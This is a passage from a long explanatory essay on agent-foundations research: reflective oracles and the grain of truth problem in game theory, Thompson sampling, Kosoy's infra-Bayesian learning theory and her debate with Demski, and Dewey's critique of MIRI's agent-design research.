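Both conditions refer to what T does when it consults this same oracle. In all other cases, the oracle may answer yes with any probability. It draws a fresh answer each time a program queries it.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts with programs that are certain to stop and output either 0 or 1. When asked whether such a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle may randomise only if that probability is exactly p. For programs that might run forever, the oracle's answer also depends on the probability of outputting 0. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50%, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 30% and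 no for every p above 50%, and it may give any answer in between. Because of this freedom, a reflective oracle is not a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that no program can use reflective oracles to decide reliably whether other programs halt.

An oracle must be able to satisfy the definition even when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let L be a program that asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. L can ask this because a program can obtain its own source code by a standard construction. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, then L outputs 0 with probability q and 1 with probability 1 − q.

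If q is below 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer yes, which makes q equal to 1, a contradiction. If q is above 1/2, L outputs 0 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer no, which makes q equal to 0, also a contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question yes with probability exactly 1/2. This is consistent because L then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so neither condition applies and the oracle may randomize its answer.

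If L instead queries the oracle about whether L's probability of outputting 1 is above 80%, the same reasoning gives q = 20%, and L outputs 1 exactly 80% of the time. A logical inductor handles the sentence about its own 80-cent price similarly, although its price only approaches 80 cents over time. The contrary program can't make the oracle wrong by repeating its query a hundred times and using the majority answer, because the proof that reflective oracles exist also covers such programs.

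### How two programs come to play matching pennies

Game theory textbooks define a game by first listing its players. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a theory that didn't need such a list, because players in the physical world are "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". They cite Ken Binmore, who observed in 1987 that a machine given its opponents' design can predict them perfectly, but not while also playing the game.

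Their agent has a program that describes its surroundings, and that description may include the programs of other agents. To choose between action 1 and action 0, the agent uses an auxiliary program E. Let u(1) and u(0) be the utilities that follow if the agent takes each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. E outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

The agent's auxiliary program, E, has an overall probability above 1/2 of outputting 1 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. Because the agent makes this single query instead of running E, two agents whose auxiliary programs refer to each other don't fall into an infinite loop.

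In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a and b be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher, respectively, show heads. The matcher wins with probability b if it shows heads and 1 − b if it shows tails, so by the formula its auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability b. The mismatcher's auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

Suppose b is above 1/2. The oracle must then answer yes to the matcher, so the matcher always shows heads and a = 1. The mismatcher's auxiliary program then outputs 1 with probability 0, so the oracle must answer no to the mismatcher and b = 0, a contradiction. If b is below 1/2, the matcher always shows tails, so the mismatcher always shows heads and b = 1, another contradiction. So b = 1/2. The same argument applied to the mismatcher's question gives a = 1/2. Each player shows heads half the time, which is the only Nash equilibrium.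 All the randomness in their play comes from the oracle's answers, since neither agent's own program tosses a coin.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that in every game with finitely many players and actions, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the reflective conditions on the questions they ask. They also showed that for any equilibrium of such a game, provided its payoffs are rational numbers, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. If two drivers must each pick a side of the road, one reflective oracle sends both to the left and another sends both to the right. The theory therefore explains why the drivers pick the same side, but not why they pick that side rather than the other, and the explanation requires both drivers to consult the same oracle.

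The agents in this construction follow causal decision theory, which judges an action by the effects it would bring about. Fallenstein and colleagues note a similarity to a condition that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss adding to that theory, which is that a choice should still look best once the agent takes into account that it is making that choice. For example, a player of matching pennies who settles on heads or tails against an opponent who can predict them should expect to lose and wish for the other side, so only tossing a coin meets the condition.

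### Why such an oracle exists

Consistent answers are easy to find for one contrary program or two players. But a reflective oracle must answer every question about every program at once, and each answer can change what many other programs do.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by imagining an enormous table. For every question it lists a chance that the oracle answers yes, and for every program it lists a chance that the program outputs 1. A rule then gives the corrections that the table allows:

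- If the listed chance for a program is above p, the corrected answer to the question about p is yes. If it is below p, the corrected answer is no. If it equals p, any chance of a yes will do.
- If a program's next step is to toss a fair coin, its corrected chance is the average of the listed chances for the two states it might enter. If its next step is to consult the oracle, the average gives each state the weight that the table lists for the corresponding answer.

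A table that is among its own allowed corrections describes a reflective oracle. Ky Fan's extension of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires that anything between two allowed corrections also be allowed, and that the allowed corrections leave no gap as the table changes. The oracle meets these conditions because it may randomise at exact ties. If it had to give a definite answer at 50%, the correct answer about the contrary program would jump from yes to no with nothing in between, and the proof would fail. Garrabrant and colleagues removed the same kind of jump from their market by requiring traders' orders to change continuously with the price.

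For small sets of questions, John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium is enough to show that consistent answers exist. Suppose there are n questions, and the programs in them query the oracle only about one another, at most B times each. Fallenstein and colleagues build a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. For the contrary program alone, the game has three players. Any method of computing Nash equilibria will therefore find consistent answers for such a set, just as a reflective oracle can be used to find equilibria.

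The general proof doesn't show how to find the oracle, but Leike and colleagues gave a procedure in 2016. At stage k, their search considers the first k questions and allows only chances that are multiples of 2^(−k). It runs each program for k steps and checks whether the provisional answers already violate the definition. If they don't, it moves on to k + 1 questions and a finer scale. If no refinement passes the check, it backs up and tries another branch. Each stage has finitely many possibilities, so the search can back up to it only finitely often, and the answers eventually settle. This makes the oracle limit-computable, which MIRI described as one of the paper's main novelties.

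### A class that contains its own best responders

AIXI is not in its own list of hypotheses because some programs never produce their next output, and no ordinary program can always determine which ones. Leike and colleagues solved this by giving both the agents and their environments access to a reflective oracle, which puts the agents within their own list of hypotheses.

The construction begins with a list of all programs that may toss coins and consult one fixed reflective oracle. The oracle is then used to fill in any missing probability for each program. In the earlier example, a program outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50% and otherwise runs forever. A second program can query the oracle about one value of p after another to home in on the point where the answers change from yes to no. If that point is 40%, the completed program outputs 1 with probability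 40% and 0 with probability 60%. Every program on the list now describes a possible environment with no missing probability.

Leike and colleagues then show that a Bayesian's mixture of all these environments is itself on the list. A program that consults the oracle can approximate the mixture from below, and the oracle completes this program as it does any other. This works for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, including one that, like Solomonoff's, favours short programs.

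A program that queries the oracle can also carry out an optimal strategy for any environment on the list. Discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing, so the program can estimate the value of each action to any precision. Estimates alone can't establish an exact tie, so the program compares two actions using the same kind of oracle query as the matcher and mismatcher. If the actions are tied, either answer is fine. Deterministic optimal strategies always exist too, but programs with the oracle typically can't carry them out.

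A Bayesian agent is therefore itself a program that consults the oracle. Its hypotheses include every environment that a program can describe, including those that contain other such agents. Tit for tat, which caused a problem for the small list in the prisoner's dilemma, causes none here, because the class also contains the best replies to beliefs that include tit for tat.

This does not contradict Nachbar, because some of the class's randomising strategies have no deterministic counterparts in it. One such strategy queries the oracle in round t about what program number t would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is a numbered program, so in the round with its number it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes in that round. The class can therefore have Nachbar's other three properties.

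Foster and Young's argument fails here because the players' payoffs must be numbers that a program can compute, so nature cannot disturb them by arbitrary real amounts. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle influences the players' exact beliefs through the probabilities it assigns to programs that never halt, which can make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. The players are then indifferent between the two and willing to randomise. Foster and Young's theorem still holds for the games they describe. Someone who thinks real payoffs always contain a little noise could reasonably regard the exact ties as an artefact of the oracle.

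Miller and Sanchirico's complaint also applies here, in a new form. The players agree about what is possible because they share an oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption of a shared oracle is critical and hard to justify.

### Why Bayesians can fail where Thompson samplers succeed

Leike and colleagues show that if the agents know the game and one another's strategies, there are oracle-computable strategies that are each optimal given the others. These strategies are also subgame perfect, meaning that they remain optimal even after moves that no agent actually makes.

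Learning is harder, especially when the agents don't know which game they are playing. A Bayes-optimal agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, and it can keep choosing badly forever even though its prior contains a grain of truth. In Leike and colleagues' example, two Bayesians play matching pennies without knowing it. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. The matcher could win every round by always showing heads, and the mismatcher could win every round if it noticed the matcher's pattern.

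Both stick to their routines because each has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior, which makes it almost certain that any departure will bring zero reward forever. The mismatcher keeps showing heads because a third of the available reward is better than nothing, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its belief. The theory of Bayesian learning guarantees that its predictions about what happens when it shows heads will become accurate, but not that it will learn what would happen if it showed tails.

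Knowing the rules would protect both players from this trap. A player who knows the game is matching pennies can toss a coin each round and expect to win half the time against any opponent, so no belief about the opponent could make winning a third of the rounds look like the best available result. In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, a player may still hold false beliefs about how an opponent would react to a move the player never makes, but the payoffs limit the harm those beliefs can do.

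Thompson sampling gets agents out of the trap when they don't know the game. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a period as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Each period must cover nearly all of the discounted future. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, 44 rounds cover 99% of the total. The mismatcher eventually draws the hypothesis that tails is harmless, shows tails, and finds that no disaster follows. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would average over its hypotheses and never run that test, because the expected loss is too high.

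Earlier work by Leike and others had shown that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. Let V* be the highest expected future reward that any strategy could earn from the agent's present situation, and V the expected future reward of the agent's own strategy. Optimality in mean says that the average gap between V* and V shrinks to zero over time. Because the oracle's class contains every environment the players could face, this single-agent theorem applies to each of them. For every ε greater than 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response approaches 1, so the players approach an ε-Nash equilibrium. This holds in every computable game of this kind, even if the players do not know at first that they have opponents.

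Asymptotic optimality is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it compares an agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent that takes an action leading to zero reward forever counts as optimal from then on, since no strategy could earn more. Bayes-optimal agents avoid any action they believe is such a trap, even if they are wrong, while Thompson samplers converge partly because they sometimes fall into traps. The equilibrium that Thompson samplers reach is also weaker than the one fully informed agents play, because the samplers may still be wrong about situations that never arise. And the theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes.

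### What the later paper proved and corrected

The theorem about Thompson samplers does not cover Kalai and Lehrer's own players, who maximise expected reward and do no extra exploring. In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote, without giving a proof, that convergence for those players followed immediately from the earlier theorem, provided everyone knew the game and knew that the others were Bayesian.

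Leike and Taylor returned to the problem with Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter. Their preprint is dated September 2024 and went online in August 2025. It doesn't seem to have been revised or published in a journal since. They write that the 2016 paper did not "fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. The 2016 announcement of a solution therefore went beyond what had been proved on the point that gave the problem its name.

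To supply the missing proof, Wyeth and colleagues need a single strategy, ζ, that can represent a player's uncertainty about an opponent. It must belong to the class, and for each strategy in the class, it must give every sequence of moves at least some fixed fraction of the probability that strategy does. If a player's weights add up to 1, a weighted average of all the strategies works. But Solomonoff-style weights add up to less than 1, and programs can approximate them only from below. To predict the next move, a program has to divide the probability of the sequence including that move by the probability of the sequence so far. If its estimate of the divisor is too low, the result may be too high.

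Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a program Q that refers to itself. The oracle fills in Q's missing probability as it does for every program, and Q divides by the completed probability. Q can do this without simulating itself because it queries the oracle about its own code. The completed version of Q is the strategy ζ they need.

With ζ as each player's model of each opponent, Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold, so in any computable game that Bayesian players know and repeat forever, their play almost surely ends up staying close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care very little about the future end up showing heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because Bayesian players don't have to randomise. A player who always has a deterministic best reply could in principle never randomise, but those replies may lie outside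 the class.

Their paper also allows more than two actions. The 2016 definition covered only programs that output 0 or 1. If it were applied separately to rock, paper and scissors for a program that never halts, the oracle could treat each move as 90% likely. Wyeth and colleagues require the implied probabilities to add up to 1, and prove again that such oracles exist and that some are limit-computable. A further refinement lets one oracle serve players with different sets of actions, as well as an environment that sends them observations.

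One of Wyeth and colleagues' corrections narrows the result for Thompson samplers. An agent that draws a hypothesis at random using Solomonoff-style weights sometimes draws nothing, because the weights add up to less than 1. Leike and colleagues had called this shortfall unimportant. Wyeth and colleagues therefore prove that a program with the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling only for priors whose weights add up to 1 and which a program can compute to any chosen precision. They considered several ways of using the oracle to repair the other priors and found none that clearly worked.

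The title of Wyeth and colleagues' paper mentions extensive-form games, in which players move over time and may see different things, as in poker. Leike and colleagues' 2016 definition already included every infinitely long game of this kind with finitely many players, although their paper only summarised the results and left the proofs to Leike's doctoral thesis. Wyeth and colleagues credit that paper with the convergence theorem for unknown games and give a fuller account of the theorem. They also use the class to construct an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

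They leave open whether reflective oracles are central to the grain of truth problem or just one of many ways to solve it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) pursues the same property with a different oracle, which answers questions about the universal predictor the agents use.

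## The learning-theoretic case that both answers aim at the wrong target

Logical induction concerns what a reasoner should believe, and reflective oracles concern how agents behave once they can model one another. Vanessa Kosoy thinks a theory of agents should start with learning instead. While she was a research associate at MIRI, she and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions. They designed it to prove how much reward a learner can count on, even when none of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly.

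### Judging agents by the reward they lose

Kosoy's standard comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses rewards to learn which actions to take. Regret is how much less reward the learner earns in an environment than the best strategy would. Someone facing ten slot machines with unknown payouts has to give up some winnings while finding the best one. If they keep testing the other machines but less and less often, their average regret per play shrinks towards zero. A regret bound limits the total regret, and it must hold for every environment in some class.

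Kosoy prefers such criteria to theories about what happens inside an agent. She argues that researchers can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but should be able to say what an intelligent agent is.

By this standard, Kosoy finds little of value in logical induction. She says it has no interesting guarantees in reinforcement learning and reproduces updateless behaviour only in trivial ways. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made its observations. The logical induction criterion limits traders' winnings but not the reward an agent loses by acting on the prices, and an agent that acts badly may never see the evidence that would correct it. Kosoy objects that the theory leaves out the part she would start with, not that any of its theorems is mistaken.

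She is more generous to reflective oracles. She considers them significant progress because they show that the grain of truth problem can be solved in principle, and they give researchers a formal setting for studying agents whose hypotheses include one another. But she has three reservations.

The least serious problem with reflective oracles is that nobody can compute them, since limited versions may exist. A harder problem is that agents must share the same oracle. Limited versions would probably come in many kinds, and nothing guarantees a good outcome when agents with different kinds meet. A reflective oracle in effect fixes an equilibrium for every game in advance, so it skips the negotiation that real agents would need. In an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI alignment research, Kosoy called the approach "very fragile" for this reason.

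Her remaining and perhaps deepest reservation is that other agents are only one example of things too complex for an agent to model in full. She expects an agent that can cope with such things in general to behave well towards other agents too. It is unclear what a reflective oracle contributes when the complex thing is not another agent.

### A pattern in half the bits

Kosoy's usual illustration is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent can learn. A person would soon notice the zeros and rely on them.

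A Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, and a bad guess about those can discredit a correct claim about the even ones. Suppose that under hypothesis A, every even bit is 0 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 99%, while under hypothesis B, every bit is a fair coin toss. A Bayesian who starts with equal confidence in both sees 40 bits, in which all 20 even bits are 0 and ten of the 20 odd bits are 1. The odds are now about 100 million to one in favour of B, so this Bayesian thinks the next even bit is about as likely to be 1 as 0.

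Adding a hypothesis C, which says that the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair tosses, fixes the problem in this example. But the usual bound on a Bayesian mixture covers its total loss over all the bits, so in principle good predictions of the odd bits could offset bad predictions of the even ones.

Solomonoff's mixture includes C along with every other computable hypothesis. Whether it learns patterns of this kind was an open question for six years. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that the answer depends on whether the mixture is normalised, so that its probabilities for the next bit being 0 or 1 add up to 1. The normalised mixture eventually predicts any pattern that a program can compute, however irregular the rest of the sequence. The unnormalised mixture can fail even when each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it.

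Kosoy's example therefore does not make every ideal Bayesian fail. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical essay on her theory, leaves open whether the mixture still learns if the even bits are 0 only with some fixed probability, and whether an agent that acts on such a mixture would do as well as one that only predicts. But a limited agent cannot use Solomonoff's mixture, and its smaller mixture may resemble the one containing only A and B.

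An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be limited to the claim about the even bits. This hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every even bit is certain to be 0. In some of these distributions every odd bit is 1, in some the odd bits are random, and in others they encode the answers to the halting problem. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The agent still has a prior, which assigns probabilities to sets like this one. Another set might contain the distributions under which the even bits are all 1, and a third those under which they are the binary digits of π.

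Filan asked Kosoy why a Bayesian could not average over the distributions in such a set. She replied that the average is itself a single distribution, with definite predictions about the bits the hypothesis was meant to leave open. Any distribution a limited agent can compute has limited complexity, so a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is equally simple.

### How the worst case gives a guarantee

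An infra-Bayesian agent judges each action by its worst case within the set. Suppose that before each bit the agent can guess its value or pass. A correct guess earns $1, a wrong guess earns nothing and a pass earns 40 cents. Under the hypothesis that the even bits are 0, guessing 0 on an even bit earns $1 in every case. On an odd bit, either guess might earn nothing, so the agent passes. It earns $1.40 for each pair of bits, whatever the odd bits are.

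A Bayesian certain of hypothesis C also earns $1 on each even bit. It values a guess on an odd bit at 50 cents, so it guesses and expects to earn $1.50 per pair. If something in the world makes each odd bit the opposite of the guess, the Bayesian earns only $1 per pair. Adding a hypothesis that describes this trick would solve the problem, but the Bayesian would need another hypothesis for every other trick. But if the odd bits really are fair tosses, the infra-Bayesian earns 10 cents less per pair than it could have.

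The agent must also learn which of its hypotheses to rely on. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a definition of regret for this situation. They call a model M true if the world's behaviour always stays within the set of distributions that M allows. The world may change over time and react to what the agent has done. Let v(M) be the highest reward per round that any action earns in its worst case under M. After T rounds, the regret relative to M is

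T · v(M) − (expected total reward)

in whichever environment allowed by M makes this figure largest. In the betting example, a round is a pair of bits and v(M) is $1.40. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average earnings approach at least $1.40 per round.

Several models can be true at once, and the guarantee holds for each of them. If the odd bits are all 1 and one of the agent's models predicts this, that model is worth $2 per round, and the agent's earnings per round must approach $2. The agent still needs at least one true model, so realizability remains an assumption, but it is a much weaker one because the model need not be complete.

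The simplest proof that such learning is possible uses the slot machines again. The learner mostly plays the machine with the best average so far and tests the others less and less often. The payouts may come from an adversary that knows this method, as long as it stays within the true set. The adversary can't hold the best machine's average below its worst-case value for long. It can make a bad machine look good only by paying out on it, so the learner loses nothing.

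### When the world is kinder than expected

A worst-case guarantee allows an agent to act foolishly when things go better than the worst case. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand and has no model of anything else. The agent's guarantee is based on everything else going as badly as possible. If the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, it has already done better than the guarantee requires, so it could touch the stove and still satisfy the regret bound.

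More detailed hypotheses narrow this gap, even when they are only approximately right. Suppose the bad bits are exactly those at square-free positions, which are positions not divisible by any square number above 1. The agent has no hypothesis that describes this rule, but it has one in which every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is good. An adversary who obeys that hypothesis could make two thirds of the bits bad, whereas about 61% are bad in the actual sequence.

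If a learner responded to the square-free sequence by making a harmful mistake in every round, the adversary could trade 6 percentage points of bad bits for those mistakes. The adversary does better this way if a mistake causes more than about 6% of the loss that a bad bit causes, so a learner with low regret on the approximate hypothesis can't have that weakness. The essay calls this the main hope of the theory, but describes the general guarantees proved so far as "pretty weak". Nobody has described a collection of hypotheses that is detailed enough to explain most of an agent's good luck and small enough to fit inside the agent.

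In the discussion below the essay, a defender of the theory replied that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if doing so might be beneficial under some plausible hypothesis. A rich prior will always contain such a hypothesis, so some testing is unavoidable. The essay's author accepted that agents must explore but still found it strange that good weather could cancel a guarantee about stoves.

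### Acting as if the predictor is right

Kosoy also uses worst-case choice to explain updateless behaviour. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1 million only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. After heads, refusing saves $100, so an agent that considers only the future refuses.

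The infra-Bayesian agent uses a hypothesis that leaves the prediction open and assigns infinite utility to any outcome that proves the prediction wrong. Since the predictor is never wrong, the agent never sees anything that contradicts this hypothesis. The agent plans for the worst case, which is never an infinitely good outcome, so it plans as if the prediction will be right, and it pays. Kosoy and Appel later found a less artificial version, in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event in the theory.

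The agent must also avoid changing its mind after heads. If it only updated every distribution in its set, it would ignore the tails branch and refuse to pay. The full theory therefore adds to each distribution a constant that tracks the expected utility in the branches that did not happen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies this constant as a difference between infra-Bayesianism and earlier work with sets of probabilities.

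According to Kosoy, an agent that plays such a game repeatedly will converge to the updateless payoff if the relevant hypothesis is in its prior. She acknowledges an exception for games whose outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Having the agent occasionally act at random fixes this, but she told AXRP that the fix seemed "a little hacky".

### Partial models of other agents

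An agent that cannot simulate an equally powerful opponent may still notice regularities in the opponent's behaviour. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies chooses among coins with different biases and tosses one each round. Under the hypothesis that the opponent may do anything, a fair coin gives the best guarantee, winning half the rounds on average. Under another hypothesis, the opponent has at least a 70% chance of showing heads each round, whatever has happened before, so a coin that always lands heads wins at least 70% of rounds on average. If the second hypothesis is true, a learner with low regret will approach that rate.

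Two equal players can hold hypotheses like these about each other without a shared oracle, because a rough description of an agent can be much simpler than the agent. But they get less than reflective oracles provide, since the guarantee covers each player's reward and doesn't ensure that they reach an equilibrium.

Kosoy's first proposal for the grain of truth problem already used incomplete models, but it selected the strategy whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative was smallest. She rejected plain worst-case choice at that stage because a single hypothesis broad enough to cover every slot machine guarantees only the minimum payout, whatever the agent has seen. Infra-Bayesianism can use worst-case choice because the agent has many narrower hypotheses and competes with the worst-case value of each true one.

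A worst-case guarantee is most informative in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and is much weaker in games where both players can gain. Suppose that in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a player who cooperates alone gets 0. An agent that knows nothing about its opponent can guarantee itself only 1 per round, by always defecting. According to *fixed points in mortal population games*, the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, shows that an equilibrium can give the players any achievable payoffs above the levels they could secure alone, so a guarantee of the secure level rules out almost none of the possible equilibrium payoffs.

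Kosoy expects to do better. She told AXRP that infra-Bayesian players should converge to rationalizable strategies, which are those a player could defend as best replies to some reasonable belief about the others, but she had not proved it. *infra bayesian haggling* develops another of her ideas as a direction for research. This is a learning algorithm that, in repeated games, "arguably" leads to outcomes where no player could gain without another losing. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor announced the theory and listed the grain of truth problem among those it was built to solve, but qualified the mention of applications to several agents with "more speculatively".

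The theorems proved so far mostly concern zero-sum play. Appel and Kosoy study an agent that plays T episodes of H steps each in a world with S states and A actions. An adversary chooses each next state's probabilities from a set that the agent doesn't know. This setup is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Apart from logarithmic factors, their regret bound is H√(S³AT), compared with an earlier bound of H²∛(SAT²). For a million episodes, the factor that depends on T falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

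They measure regret against the worst-case value because regret against the best strategy in hindsight, a more ambitious standard, can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Their method for estimating the unknown sets imitates a prediction market, so Kosoy's programme has returned to a device much like the one at the centre of logical induction.

Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any efficient algorithm achieves a comparable bound. Such an algorithm exists for players who can see their opponent's actions, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural for an agent in the physical world. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) describes a special case where efficient learning is possible, given a subroutine that finds the best hypothesis. In that case the learner knows the adversary's set in advance, whereas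 Kosoy's learner has to discover it.

An agent can also get guarantees against an unpredictable opponent without set-valued hypotheses. In *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a Bayesian agent that is uncertain about the rules of a zero-sum game. In each episode, the agent uses Thompson sampling to draw a version of the game and plays an equilibrium strategy for it. They bound its expected regret relative to equilibrium play, even if the opponent uses an arbitrary learning algorithm. The agent needs no grain of truth about the opponent because equilibrium play in a zero-sum game protects against the worst case. But it does need a prior over the rules, and Kosoy is mainly concerned with worlds too complicated for such a prior to describe.

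### Whether agents need beliefs about logic

In 2019 Kosoy and Abram Demski, who co-wrote the survey of embedded agency, debated whether capable agents need beliefs about logic at all. Kosoy thought that a hypothesis should ultimately be about what the agent will perceive, so it can be judged by the accuracy of its predictions alone. She doubted that proving theorems about programs would have any practical benefit that a simpler approach couldn't provide.

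Demski replied that a similar argument would count against prediction, since an agent that wants reward could learn from rewards alone without predicting anything. Yet a theory that ignored prediction would miss something important, because an agent that has watched a situation for a while can often act well in it on the first attempt. He thought reasoning gives the same kind of advantage at an earlier stage. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through positions before playing a game.

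Demski also pointed out that people can estimate how likely an unproved mathematical statement is to be true, and he wanted a theory of reasoning to explain what it means to do this well. He conceded that logical induction requires far too much computation to be how people do it. But it had greatly improved his understanding of how mathematicians form conjectures, and he counted that as a success whether or not it ever led to a better regret bound.

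Kosoy answered the point about chess with a proposal she called Turing reinforcement learning. The agent has access to a computer and treats the outputs of programs as further observations. Suppose it finds that part of its environment behaves like a short but slow program. A much longer program gives the same answers quickly, but the agent would need a vast number of observations of the world to pick it out from other long programs. But in its spare time, the agent can run both programs on the computer, learn that they agree and then rely on the fast one. It would be learning by thinking, without proving theorems. Kosoy presented this as a rough idea and had not worked out the details.

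Each of them conceded some points. Kosoy said that logical induction had helped move her from pure Bayesianism towards incomplete models, though she didn't think logic was the important part of it. She also agreed that an agent could improve its reasoning on programs it can run and then apply what it learned to harder ones. Demski accepted that a theory of agents needs learning-theoretic criteria and that Kosoy's proposal would capture some of what he wanted. He had no precise conjecture about what reasoning adds to an agent's reward.

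Kosoy and Demski continued to disagree about whether logic belongs in the theory. Kosoy knew of natural models showing how prediction helps an agent do well but none showing how logic does, and she said she would be very interested to be proved wrong. Demski was looking for a new notion of regret that would include the benefits of reasoning.

In her later AXRP interview, Kosoy described logical uncertainty as the same problem she was working on, since in both cases a limited agent cannot describe its world precisely. That explains how an agent might act sensibly without settling a mathematical question, but it doesn't yet explain the ability Demski started from. Mathematicians who have seen the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture are fairly confident that it is true, whereas a set of distributions that leaves the conjecture entirely open gives it no particular probability.

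## The case that the problems were left rather than solved

Kosoy thinks a theory of agents should have started elsewhere. Other people close to the work have given simpler reasons for turning away from it. Some doubted that it would help anyone build a safe machine, some thought the programme had failed as an institution, and some thought too little time was left. If those reasons explain why research on the two problems declined, the decline is poor evidence that anyone had solved them.

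### Doubts about its use for real systems

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety research, published his assessment of MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent design". He understood this research as an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, and he listed logical uncertainty among its topics. He and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, but no version persuaded them or seemed to capture MIRI's views. He instead gave a simple case that people may at some point be unable to correct an advanced AI system, that designers with no satisfying account of how it should reason will probably make many mistakes before then, and that even a small mistake could be catastrophic.

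Dewey agreed that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory are unsatisfying in most of the ways MIRI had described, and that designers need some account of what a system is doing that justifies confidence in it. But he doubted that axioms would provide such an account. He had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix its problems. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest precedents, and neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. Someone might call a neural network that predicts its inputs a rough version of Solomonoff induction, but that description might be useless for understanding how the network fails. Any approximation efficient enough to run might also lose the properties that made the axioms attractive, though Dewey said he had gathered no evidence on that point.

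Dewey also took the cool reception of MIRI's research among computer scientists as evidence. Open Philanthropy had found the research especially hard to evaluate, so in 2016 it arranged a review of five papers or results that MIRI considered among its best. Seven professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own advisers took part, and their responses suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities could explain the reception. He believed something similar had happened in philosophy, where few people advocated MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought was good. But the few philosophers he knew to have studied that work seriously had convinced him of its value, and he had heard nothing comparable from computer scientists.

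Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for alternatives, mainly training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought it possible but unlikely that such systems would need a theory of logical uncertainty to be reliable. Even at 10%, he wanted the research funded because few others would fund it.

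Soares replied that MIRI hadn't chosen logical uncertainty with a particular accident in mind. He argued that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world must handle logical as well as empirical uncertainty, and that designers who understand only the empirical kind will have to guess at key decisions. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalising complex hypotheses and searching a tree of possible moves, and he considered Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents. Bayesian arguments help machine learning researchers justify their methods, and Soares expected a good formal model of reasoning under logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. When Dewey asked which foreseeable failures the research would address, MIRI answered that it should help in a general way with many of them, and that open problems rarely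 matched failures one to one.

This exchange took place less than a year and a half after the logical induction paper appeared, and neither side treated the problem as finished. Dewey described researchers as still developing a satisfying theory. Soares, who had co-written the paper, explained in the present tense why MIRI worked on logical uncertainty.

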